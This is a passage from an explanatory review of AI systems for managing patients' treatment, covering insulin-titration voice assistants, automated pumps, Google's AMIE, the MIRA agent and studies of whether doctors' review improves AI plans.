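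Nayak and colleagues credit frequent dose changes and patients' willingness to follow the protocol for most of the benefit. They did not compare the assistant with an ordinary phone app using the same rules, so it is unknown how much the voice contributed. Nayak and Vakili founded a company to sell the technology. In a Stanford news article, *'Smart speaker' shows potential for better self-management of Type 2 diabetes*, Flynn (2024) reported that the assistant's users needed far fewer appointments, but Nayak and colleagues' paper gives the same average for both groups.

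A clinician had approved the rules for every patient in this trial, so the assistant was acting within a protocol, as defined earlier. Even so, supporters of more autonomous medical AI have since cited the trial.

### One week of readings

Protocols differ between patients, so this example uses typical published numbers. An invented patient who weighs 80 kg injects 20 units of insulin every evening. Her target is a fasting reading of 80 to 130 mg/dL (4.4 to 7.2 mmol/L), the usual range given by the Indian Health Service, the US agency that provides care to Native Americans. If three readings average above 130, her dose goes up by 2 units. This follows an American Diabetes Association example of adding 2 units every three days, reproduced in Diabetes Education Services' *Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2* (2024). If any reading is below 70, her dose goes down by 4 units at once, the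 larger of the cuts suggested in *Practical guidance on the initiation, titration, and switching of basal insulins*.

| Day | Fasting reading (mg/dL) | What the protocol does | Dose that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 172 | Waits for three readings | 20 units |
| Tuesday | 165 | Waits | 20 units |
| Wednesday | 158 | Average is 165, so adds 2 | 22 units |
| Thursday | 150 | Waits for three new readings | 22 units |
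| Friday | 146 | Waits | 22 units |
| Saturday | 139 | Average is 145, so adds 2 | 24 units |
| Sunday | 66 | Below 70, so subtracts 4 | 20 units |

By Sunday she is back at the dose she started with. Suppose she had walked for hours on Saturday and eaten little. The American Diabetes Association advises looking for the cause of a low reading first, and lowering the dose by 10 to 20% only if there is no clear reason. A nurse who heard about the walk might have kept the dose higher and talked about eating enough on active days. The protocol lowers the dose without checking for a cause. This mistake is on the safer side, since a few more days of high sugar will probably do her less harm than another low night.

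Missing information can also make a reading useless. If she had forgotten Thursday's injection, Friday's result would not show whether 22 units was enough. The Stanford assistant changed a dose only when strict conditions on both readings and injections were met, and its users gave it data on an average of 50 of the 56 days. A patient who checked in twice a week would have had fewer dose changes.

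An accurate reading can still suggest the wrong dose change. High blood sugar in the morning normally means too little insulin, but in some patients it follows a sharp rise after blood sugar falls too low during the night. These patients need a lower dose, according to *An introduction to insulin use in type 2 diabetes mellitus*. The protocol in the table would raise it and could make the next night's low worse. Late meals also cause problems because insulin taken for the meal may still be working at bedtime, according to *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem*.

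The maximum dose matters because raising basal insulin above about 0.5 units per kilogram of body weight a day, which is 40 units for this patient, does little. The Indian Health Service advises considering another kind of drug at that point. Under a good protocol, the voice assistant would stop raising the dose and refer the case to her clinician, who can discuss the alternatives with her.

### From the trial to a product

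Nayak and Vakili's company, UpDoc, now has a product that uses a language model to talk to patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared it on 23 December 2025. In June 2026, UpDoc announced it as the first FDA-cleared product of its kind with a patient-facing language model, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026).

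The dose still comes from fixed rules. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, clinicians choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target and the method of adjustment. But UpDoc covers not only basal insulin but also mealtime and mixed insulins, which the Stanford trial did not test.

UpDoc obtained clearance by showing that its product was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin system. This did not require a new trial in patients, and the FDA's entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable". The company did test whether patients and clinicians could use the product without dangerous mistakes. *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care* reports that d-Nav has done better than standard care. That result supports the general approach but can't show how reliably UpDoc's language model records what a patient tells it. If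 a patient says 115 and the model passes on 150, the rules will calculate the dose from the wrong number.

The FDA also agreed in advance that UpDoc could later change the default target range, the number of readings it averages and the highest dose a clinician can set, if it tests the changes and informs users. A clinician who accepts the defaults next year could therefore be approving slightly different rules.

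### Pumps that change the dose themselves

In an automated insulin pump system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump worn on the body delivers it. The patient doesn't need to report readings or give injections, and nobody approves the individual doses. This comes close to Level III, the most autonomous of the AMA's three levels.

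The clinician still prescribes the pump and, depending on the model, enters settings such as how much insulin to give for a certain amount of carbohydrate. The user can often choose a glucose target within limits. With most pumps, the user must also announce meals, because injected insulin acts too slowly to catch up with a rise in glucose that the sensor has only just detected. The user also changes the sensor, refills the insulin and responds to alarms.

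Researchers are trying to remove the need for meal announcements. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which six adults with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, used a pump algorithm called AIDANET. Their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 67.7% of the time without meal announcements and 70.5% of the time with a simplified way of entering meals. A week with six people is too little to establish that difference, but the result suggests that a little input from the user may still be worthwhile.

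The evidence is stronger for pumps than for the voice assistant. *Reducing the burden of diabetes through better care across the disease continuum* cites a 13-week randomised trial of 319 adults with type 2 diabetes on insulin. Automated delivery by pump lowered HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points more than a glucose sensor alone and kept glucose in range for about three more hours a day, with little hypoglycaemia in either group. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards, quoted by Low Wang (2026), recommend automated delivery over several injections a day for adults with type 2 diabetes and people with type 1. The choice of system should depend on the person's circumstances and preferences, according to the standards.

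Safin and Balta's argument that an agent with more autonomy should have less power to change things helps explain why it can be acceptable for a voice assistant to adjust insulin doses at home. A pump gives insulin in very small amounts and gets a new glucose reading within minutes, so it can stop before a small error becomes a large one. However, it cannot remove insulin it has already given, and a faulty sensor could cause it to give the wrong dose many times in an hour. The voice assistant changes a whole day's dose at once, but the patient hears the dose before she injects and can object if it sounds wrong.

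### Who does what

| Question | Voice assistant | Automated pump |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The clinician chooses the fasting target | The clinician and user choose settings within the device's limits |
| Who proposes? | Software, after the daily conversation | Software, every few minutes |
| Who approves? | The clinician, once, by approving the protocol | The clinician, by prescribing the pump and its settings |
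| Who acts? | The patient injects | The pump delivers |
| Who watches the result? | The software daily, and the clinician through the web page | The sensor continuously, the user through alarms, and the clinician at reviews |
| Who answers for harm? | Possibly the clinician, the clinic or the software company | Possibly the same people, or the makers of the pump and sensor |

The first row includes an important choice, the patient's glucose target. Marrison and colleagues want targets to reflect a patient's age, life expectancy, other illnesses and risk of hypoglycaemia. A woman who lives alone and fears a low at night may prefer a higher target than her doctor would choose. The software will follow either number, so she and her doctor need to discuss the target before anyone approves the protocol.

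No serious injury occurred in the Stanford trial, so the trial did not test the last row. An unsuitable target, a coding error, a misheard reading or an unreported change in the patient's life could cause such an injury, and each would draw attention to a different person.

### Newer trials, and drugs other than insulin

Some newer systems learn from patient data how to dose insulin. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested one on 149 adults with type 2 diabetes in three Shanghai hospitals. For five days, the software recommended insulin doses for half the patients, and senior specialists chose the doses for the rest. Glucose was in range 76.4% of the time in the software group and 73.6% of the time in the specialists' group.

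The trial tested whether the software was no more than 6 percentage points worse than experienced specialists, which is a harder test than beating usual care. The plausible results ranged from 2.7 points worse to 8 points better, so the software met that test without proving an advantage. However, the patients were in hospital with standard meals, and the trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease. Doctors also reviewed every recommendation before it took effect. They accepted 752 of 760, so the trial comes close to showing what the software would do alone, but only in a ward with doctors nearby.

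Rodrigues and colleagues found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing published from 2020 to 2025, five in type 1 diabetes. The AI systems caused no increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but the results for glucose were mixed. ABC4D, a calculator that adapts its mealtime doses to the user, showed no clear benefit. Most of the trials were small and short.

Heart failure is a better test of wider care because patients often need four kinds of drug, and reaching the recommended doses can take years. *Telemonitored standardized titration for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction* followed 60 remotely monitored patients whose doses rose at home on fixed schedules. Within 48 days, half had reached the best treatment possible for them, and all had within six months, without serious side effects from the dose changes. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much longer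 ordinary care would have taken.

At six months, only 43% of these patients were on the full target dose of all four drugs. The share taking the full dose of a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, had fallen from 73% at eight weeks to 62%, and the shares for the other three drugs had also fallen. A patient's treatment can change again after titration ends, so someone has to keep reviewing it.

There is less randomised evidence. In *TELEMETRIC-HF*, Borović, Košević and colleagues (2026) assigned 15 heart failure patients to eight weeks of continuous monitoring to guide their drug treatment, and 15 to standard care. The trial was large enough to test whether the method is practical, but too small to show whether it reduces deaths or hospital admissions. In *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration*, Gautam, GC and colleagues (2026)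 say it is uncertain how digital methods for starting these drugs and raising their doses compare with one another. Nayak and colleagues also suggest their approach for high blood pressure, but their insulin results can't show whether it would work for that condition.

Basal insulin suits a protocol unusually well because one cheap blood glucose reading the next morning usually indicates whether the dose was too low or too high. In heart failure, no daily reading can show the main benefits of treatment, which are a longer life and fewer hospital stays. Checking for harms requires several measurements, including blood pressure, heart rate, potassium and kidney tests. Several of the drugs lower blood pressure, so if a patient becomes dizzy, someone has to decide which one to reduce. ADVOCATE, the US programme to build a heart failure agent, will have to deal with such choices.

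Diabetes care soon involves more than adjusting one drug to one reading. A patient can meet her fasting target every morning and still have a high HbA1c because her blood sugar rises after meals. A protocol based only on her morning readings would leave her dose unchanged, but more basal insulin would also be the wrong treatment. She may need a different drug or insulin at mealtimes, and the choice depends on her weight, her kidneys, the cost and how many injections she is willing to take.

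## AMIE and MIRA, two research agents tested on managing patients

On 17 June 2026, *Nature* published studies of two research agents that choose among many tests and treatments instead of adjusting the dose of one drug. Google's AMIE talks with a patient over several visits and writes a plan after each one. MIRA, developed mainly in Dresden and Heidelberg, orders tests, drugs and operations inside a simulated hospital record system. Both outscored doctors on most measures, but the patients were simulated, by actors for AMIE and by a second AI program for MIRA.

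### How AMIE plans a patient's care

Earlier versions of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) mainly made diagnoses. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also does management reasoning. It uses two agents built on Google's Gemini language models. A dialogue agent chats with the patient and replies within seconds, while a slower management agent writes the management plan.

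Before each reply, the dialogue agent decides what to ask or answer next, drafts a message and revises it against a list of quality criteria. It also keeps a structured memory with a summary of the patient, possible diagnoses and the current plan. The memory carries over between visits, so AMIE can ask at the second visit whether the drug from the first one helped. Because the memory includes AMIE's working diagnosis as well as the facts, it is closer than a store of old chats to what Lin and colleagues wanted. The memory has no separate entry for the patient's own goals, though the management agent sets objectives each time it writes a plan.

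The management agent has a library of 627 guideline documents, 527 from NICE and 100 from BMJ Best Practice, a British reference service for doctors. The model can't take in the whole library at once, so it writes up to five search queries about the patient. Software compares the queries with each document's title and short summary, then gives the model the full text of about six documents, typically 30 to 50 pages each.

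During the search, the model writes four draft plans without the guidelines. It then reads the drafts and the retrieved documents and merges them into one plan with citations. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, several drafts cover more options than one, and writing them during the search saves time. The whole process still takes about 80 seconds, so the plan can lag a few messages behind the conversation. AMIE writes a final version when the conversation ends.

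The software forces the plan into fixed sections and the citations into a valid format. But a correctly formatted citation can still point to a guideline that doesn't support the recommendation. Liévin and colleagues leave automatic checking of citations to future work.

The supplement includes a sample plan by AMIE for Gurmeet, an invented man whose headaches come from an undiagnosed phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that releases stress hormones. The plan includes blood pressure readings in both arms, blood and urine tests for the tumour, a scan if those tests are positive, and a follow-up appointment in one to two weeks. It omits genetic testing and does not explicitly consider whether his blood pressure is already dangerously high. A referee noticed both gaps, and the supplement now acknowledges them. Some items in the plan, including a painkiller and the follow-up appointment, have no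 citation.

### A hundred invented patients, three visits each

The researchers tested AMIE in simulated consultations, in which trained actors play patients and examiners score the doctor, as in medical school exams. Clinicians in Canada and India wrote 100 cases in five areas of medicine, including cardiology and gastroenterology. Each case had three visits, and the later visits introduced new symptoms, test results or responses to treatment. Some patients withheld information or had several illnesses whose treatments conflicted.

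An actor went through each case twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. The doctors could take notes, reread earlier chats and search the same guideline library as AMIE. After each visit, AMIE or the doctor filled in a form with the likely diagnoses, the guidelines they considered relevant and their plan. Three specialists scored each case without knowing whose work it was, and the results use the median of their scores.

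| Share of cases with a favourable score, AMIE v doctors | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95% v 72% | 96% v 80% | 98% v 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% v 66% | 90% v 62% | 94% v 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% v 62% | 95% v 65% | 95% v 67% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 91% v 87% | 93% v 75% | 97% v 79% |
| Chose relevant guidelines | 91% v 87% | 92% v 94% | 91% v 92% |

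AMIE's largest lead was in precision. A precise plan names the drug, its dose, how to take it and for how long, rather than just recommending "an antibiotic". Part of this gap may exist because the doctors filled in the form by hand, whereas in a clinic they would enter the order in software that already contains standard doses.

AMIE did not outperform the doctors on every measure. AMIE and the doctors chose relevant guidelines about equally often. At the third visit, 88% of AMIE's plans and 90% of the doctors' avoided inappropriate tests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At that visit, 98% of AMIE's plans were free of significant errors, compared with 89% of the doctors', but the paper reports no reliable difference at the other two visits.

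The guideline row probably contains a misprint. The paper reports the gap between 91% and 87% at the first visit as statistically significant (P = 0.014). But if the two sides differed in only four of 100 cases, and all four favoured AMIE, chance would produce a result this one-sided about one time in eight (P = 0.125). The same two percentages appear for choosing guidelines, so someone may have copied them into the wrong place. A referee questioned a similar result for follow-up advice in an earlier draft, and the published version still reports 100% against 97% with P < 0.001. The much larger gaps in overall appropriateness and precision don't have this problem.

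*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gave different results. It reported that 88% of AMIE's plans and 74% of the doctors' plans were appropriate at the first visit, with no significant difference at later visits. Both versions have the same numbers of cases, doctors and actors, but 10 specialists did the scoring for the earlier one and 30 for the *Nature* version. The new scoring is the most likely reason for the change, which suggests that the size of AMIE's lead depends a good deal on who judges the plans. The discussion in *Nature* still describes the gap as closing after the first visit, which fits the 2025 figures but not the new ones.

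Specialists and actors also compared AMIE with the doctors on ten aspects of management reasoning, such as weighing the patient's preferences and adjusting the plan over time. In a typical comparison, AMIE did better in 47% of cases, the doctors did better in 7%, and about half were ties. Google's team adapted the rating scale from earlier research on clinicians, and its reliability in real care is still unknown.

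### RxQA, a test of drug knowledge

A treatment plan can name the right kind of drug but still be unsafe if it gets the dose or a warning wrong. Google's team created RxQA, a set of 600 four-option multiple-choice questions, to test drug knowledge. Half come from US drug labels and half from the British National Formulary, the standard reference for British prescribers. Gemini drafted the questions, and pharmacists corrected them and rated their difficulty. Primary care doctors and AMIE each answered the questions first from memory and then with reference material. The doctors were given the relevant label, while AMIE had to find the right entry itself.

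| Correct answers | Doctors | AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions, from memory | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Easier questions, with references | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Harder questions, from memory | 41.5% | 50.6% |
| Harder questions, with references | 47.8% | 57.9% |

Neither side reached 75%, even on the easier questions with references available. AMIE's lead was statistically significant only on the harder questions, where it got about four in ten wrong even with references.

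The researchers kept only questions that Gemini had failed to answer without the label, which probably made the test harder than normal practice. Doctors can also usually ask a pharmacist. The scores are therefore not error rates for everyday prescribing, but they support giving an agent a drug reference and running fixed checks on whatever it proposes.

A referee asked whether questions written by Gemini might favour an agent built on Gemini. Google's team replied that the pharmacists had chosen the correct answers without seeing the model's choice. The team also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on the US questions. With the drug labels, GPT-5 and a newer version of AMIE both scored 76.3%. The equal scores make a strong bias towards Gemini less likely, but they also mean a general model did as well as the specialised medical agent.

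### What the referees questioned

In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, one of the three expert referees doubted that the doctors in the test had worked as they would with real patients. The referee complained that the doctor in a rheumatoid arthritis case had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions, but thought the doctor in a second case behaved much more normally. If many of the doctors did worse than they do in their own clinics, the test overstated AMIE's lead.

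Outsiders can check this only in part. Google agreed to release all 120 cases, including 20 used during development, with AMIE's output, but Liévin and colleagues report publishing the doctors' full conversations for only two of them. AMIE isn't public, but the same referee got private access and found that it was slow and asked many questions that reminded them of a medical student's.

The referee also objected to mistakes in AMIE's reasoning that didn't appear in its final plan. For a patient with depression, the intermediate reasoning suggested teaching the patient about the symptoms of heart attack and stroke, which were irrelevant to the case. The final plan was appropriate, but the referee argued that faulty reasoning will sometimes lead to a wrong one. Another referee replied that nobody can yet remove such errors completely and that disclosing them was enough. The first referee's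 argument is stronger when an agent will act without review, because nobody has measured how often AMIE makes these mistakes or how often they end up in the plan.

Two referees asked how much AMIE's special design contributed. The researchers had rerun the consultations with AI programs as both patients and examiners to compare different set-ups. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly did better in conversation than the version of AMIE in the main test, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Adding AMIE's extra steps to the newer model brought little or no improvement. AI examiners are weaker evidence than specialists, but the result suggests that most of the recent progress comes from better general models. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that both AMIE and MIRA ran on models that were already outdated when the papers appeared. Today's models might well score higher, but a hospital adopting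 one would need to test it rather than rely on AMIE's results.

### What the simulated visits leave out

The cases covered weeks or months of illness, but the visits were only about two days apart, which probably helped the doctors remember each patient. Nobody actually took the drugs, and a missed tablet, an unexpected side effect or a change in the patient's goals could come up only if the case writer had included it. The updates between visits mostly concerned the original complaint, whereas in real long-term care a clinician often has to discover that something else has gone wrong.

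Guidelines also shaped the cases and the scoring. The authors based each case on one NICE and one BMJ document and wrote a model plan to match. Six of the 15 measures of plan quality concerned the use of guidelines. AMIE had the full text of several guidelines as input when it wrote its plans, whereas the doctors, who worked in India and Canada, had to search British documents that they may rarely use, though they had unlimited time to read them after each chat.

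Following a guideline closely isn't always the best care. Normand and colleagues' model often applied guidelines without considering the patient, and Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. AMIE scored highly for following guidelines, but the specialists also judged more of its plans appropriate overall.

Text chat can hide whether a doctor or a program is writing, but it removes what a doctor learns from a patient's voice, face or body. The test also had no pharmacist to catch errors and no ordering system with safety alerts. Because nobody's health could change during the test, the scores reflect only what specialists thought of the plans. Liévin and colleagues conclude that AMIE is not ready for clinical care.

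### A hundred real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a different version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. From April to November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their problem and presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, whereas another version withholds its advice until a doctor approves it. The doctor received the conversation and a summary before the appointment. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but only the researchers saw it.

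A trained doctor watched every chat live by screen sharing and had to step in if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if the chat badly upset the patient, or if the patient asked to stop. No chat had to be stopped, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of stopped chats could still be as high as about 3 in 100. The doctor also spoke with each patient afterwards to correct any errors AMIE had made. Because a doctor supervised every chat, the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without one, and few clinics could have a doctor watch every conversation.

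The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and those whose main language was not English. Patients couldn't take part on a mobile phone, so they needed a computer or another device.

Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's record. AMIE had included it in its list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. The clinic's doctors had received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced some of the diagnoses they recorded.

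Independent clinicians then compared AMIE's plans with the doctors' without knowing who had written each one. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of meeting the patient and reading AMIE's conversation first. They also knew the clinic, and perhaps which tests it could arrange quickly and which could wait. The simulated consultations mainly measured whether plans were appropriate, precise and in line with guidelines, but a precise order for a scan doesn't help a patient who can't get or afford it.

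The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. It also covered a single appointment for a new complaint, not months of treatment. This version of AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra medical training, whereas the one in *Nature* used an older model that Google had trained further on medical conversations. Good results for one version therefore may not hold for the other.

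### How MIRA works inside a health record

AMIE writes down what should happen, and someone else would have to enter the orders, whereas MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) enters them itself. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested MIRA in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026), using 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records. The records come from patients treated between 2008 and 2019 at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that later tested AMIE.

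MIRA begins by chatting with an AI patient, a program that answers from the history in a real patient's notes. It can then use 11 tools for tasks such as ordering blood tests, requesting scans, prescribing drugs, booking operations and admitting the patient. To order a blood test, MIRA chooses from a list of 246 and sends the request to the simulated record system in FHIR, a standard format that hospitals use to exchange health data. The system returns the result from the real patient's record, and MIRA uses it to choose its next step. A separate planning tool, based on OpenAI's o1 models, helps it decide the order of steps.

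The tools offer more than 85,000 options, most of them codes for operations and other procedures. For many fields, the software restricts MIRA to the listed options, so it cannot order a blood test that doesn't exist, but it can still order the wrong one.

An AI patient can also spoil such a test by giving away the diagnosis. The researchers found no case of this in the 933 conversations they checked. When they asked the same question in different words, the AI patient gave consistent answers more than 99% of the time. Real patients in an emergency department are less reliable because they forget things, contradict themselves and may be in too much pain to explain.

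### MIRA against ten doctors

Each of the 574 cases involved one of eight conditions: appendicitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pancreatic cancer, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or a blood clot in the lung. MIRA correctly diagnosed 88.9% of them. It was right in 98.6% of appendicitis cases but only 72.4% of pneumonia cases.

Ten doctors in two groups worked on 311 of the cases, using the same tools and AI patient. One group consisted of four fully qualified specialists. The other had two specialists and four doctors in training, representing the usual staffing of a German emergency department. On these cases, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the specialists and 71.1% for the mixed group.

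| Measure | MIRA | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% |
| Blood tests in the real record that they also ordered | 51.1% | 28.3% |
| Scans in the real record that they also ordered | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| Procedures in the real record that they also ordered | 53.5% | 38.3% |

Four specialists are too few to represent their profession, however many cases they work through, because one unusually weak or strong doctor can shift the average. The set-up may also have put them at a disadvantage. Doctors normally order blood tests in groups, but here they had to select each test separately, and the real patients had results for about 36 blood measurements. This could explain part of the gap in blood tests, and missing results can lead to wrong diagnoses.

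The results also call for caution because the study included only patients whose emergency department diagnosis corresponded to the final one. The hospital's own doctors, who saw the patients in person, had therefore identified roughly the right problem in nearly every case. The specialists in the study managed only 78.1%, which suggests that working through a chat window and an unfamiliar ordering system made the task harder than real practice. The selection also excluded patients whose diagnosis changed during their stay, who are among the hardest to treat correctly.

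Ferber and colleagues also warn that the language model may have seen some of the records during training, although access to MIMIC-IV requires registration. They think this unlikely but can't rule it out, and say the results may be an upper limit on how well MIRA would do elsewhere.

### MIRA's prescriptions and admissions

MIRA's most relevant task for long-term care was listing the medicines that patients already took at home. It recorded 95.2% of the drugs in the hospital's list, and 99.6% of those it recorded were correct. An agent that did as well with real patients could save staff time and provide a better list for checking drug interactions. But MIRA got its answers from a program with accurate notes, and real patients may not remember the names of their medicines.

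A specialist also reviewed prescriptions for 56 of MIRA's patients and found no severe drug interactions, allergy errors or doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys. Of 468 prescriptions, 457 had the correct dose amount and 453 had the correct route, such as by mouth or into a vein. The 11 wrong amounts equal about one for every five patients. One reviewer and 56 patients are too few to rule out rare but dangerous mistakes.

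In a separate test, MIRA decided whether to admit patients in 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or a clot in the lung. It admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed, but also 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. For an individual patient, an unnecessary admission is safer than being wrongly sent home, but the extra admissions would take up beds that a crowded hospital needs.

The researchers also tested whether MIRA's accuracy changed when they varied the patients. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when they changed the patient's sex. The drop was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, and they describe MIRA's performance as stable. However, with only 80 cases, the plausible range for the drop was 2.5 to 17.5 points, so a larger test is needed.

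The simulated record MIRA worked from contained results from the first 24 hours of the real hospital stay, so a drug that MIRA prescribed could not lower the patient's blood pressure or damage the kidneys. MIRA therefore never had to check whether a treatment worked and adjust it, which is most of the work in managing chronic illness. AMIE's test did include return visits, but changes in the patients' condition followed a script.

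### Other tests of agents in health records

Agents seem to be getting better at this kind of work, though the tests are hard to compare. Ferber and colleagues chose their cases partly based on an earlier study by Hager and colleagues, which also used MIMIC-IV. Hager's team concluded that the language models of the time were not reliable enough to manage complex cases alone. Their study did not include conversations with a patient or use the FHIR standard. MIRA did better than those models, especially in choosing treatments, but it had a newer model and a more complete set of tools.

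An agent's performance depends heavily on its tools. In MedAgentBench and MedMCP-Calc, the record tests described earlier, models had trouble changing a record and finding the right data in it. MIRA worked with prepared data and lists of valid orders, whereas a real hospital has duplicate entries, scanned letters and results from other clinics. MIRA's researchers also removed cases whose records lacked essential information.

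*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* adapts MIRA to run on a hospital's own computers, so patient data can stay there. The paper focuses on diagnosis and how well an agent signals its confidence, which matters for escalation. It leaves out the connection to a health record, so it adds no evidence on whether an agent can place orders safely.

Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to start by using MIRA for narrow, frequent tasks, such as checking a patient's home medicines, putting together a set of blood tests or drafting a request to another department, with a doctor reviewing each result before it takes effect. They don't propose letting MIRA run an emergency department.

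## Doctors' approval of an agent's plan, and whether it helps

MIRA's developers expect doctors to review the agent's plans, which assumes that a doctor's review will improve a plan or at least not make it worse. Google tested this assumption in 2025 with another version of AMIE, and the reviewing doctors did not reliably improve the agent's work. A year later, an essay in a leading medical journal argued that doctors' review will make care worse as AI gets better.

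### An agent that withholds its advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes "guardrailed AMIE", or g-AMIE, which asks patients about their symptoms, medicines and medical history but gives no individual medical advice (a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient). A separate guardrail agent checks each message before the patient sees it and, if it contains such advice, rewrites it up to three times. When a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

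After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor reads both alongside the full conversation, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor can do this hours later, whereas in the Boston study a doctor had to watch every chat live. Vedadi and colleagues place this arrangement at Level I of the AMA's scale because nothing reaches the patient until a doctor approves it.

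The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Only half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician associates, who work under a doctor's supervision, to handle independently. Actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. One group had 20 primary care doctors with about five years' practice or less, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history without giving advice, then write a note and a draft message.

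Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Independent doctors then rated the work before and after the edits.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
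| Warning signs covered in the questions | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Messages the reviewer agreed to send | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Favourable rating of the overall result after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

An AI program scored the diagnoses, so that row is weaker evidence than the doctors' ratings. Treatment planning was harder for g-AMIE and both human groups. In similar automatic scoring, g-AMIE's plans included only 38.5% of the next steps in the model answers, compared with 33 to 34% for the human groups.

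The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians. Doctors learn to form a diagnosis while they ask questions and to discuss it with the patient, and nobody had trained these doctors to hold it back. Vedadi and colleagues warn that the results don't show how well any of the groups would do in normal practice.

Doctors reviewing a g-AMIE case did not speak to the patient, but the review still took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. Doctors also took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote more.

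### What the reviewers changed

The reviewing doctors thought that about 40% of the sections they read needed a change likely to matter clinically. They most often changed the plan. They added important tests, arranged more urgent care, inserted safety warnings and shortened long passages. They also corrected details that the note's writer had invented or misremembered. These errors occurred at a rate of 12.5% for g-AMIE and 14 to 21% for the human groups. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

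The independent raters nevertheless found that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. By comparison, edits improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. In g-AMIE's plans, the reviewers tended to improve the follow-up arrangements but weaken the choice of tests. The raters also judged that the reviewer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43% of cases.

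If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in twenty, so the harm is uncertain. Some of the changes may also reflect differences in taste, since reviewers often deleted g-AMIE's reasons for its diagnosis to shorten the note, and a rater may have valued those reasons. A strong list of diagnoses also has more room to get worse than better. The reviewers had no training in the task and couldn't contact a patient directly to resolve a doubt, as a doctor in a clinic could. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that doctors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses more accurate, but it can't show whether review would help in a working clinic.

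### The argument that review makes care worse

In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already matches or beats doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, they expect a doctor's corrections to make care worse.

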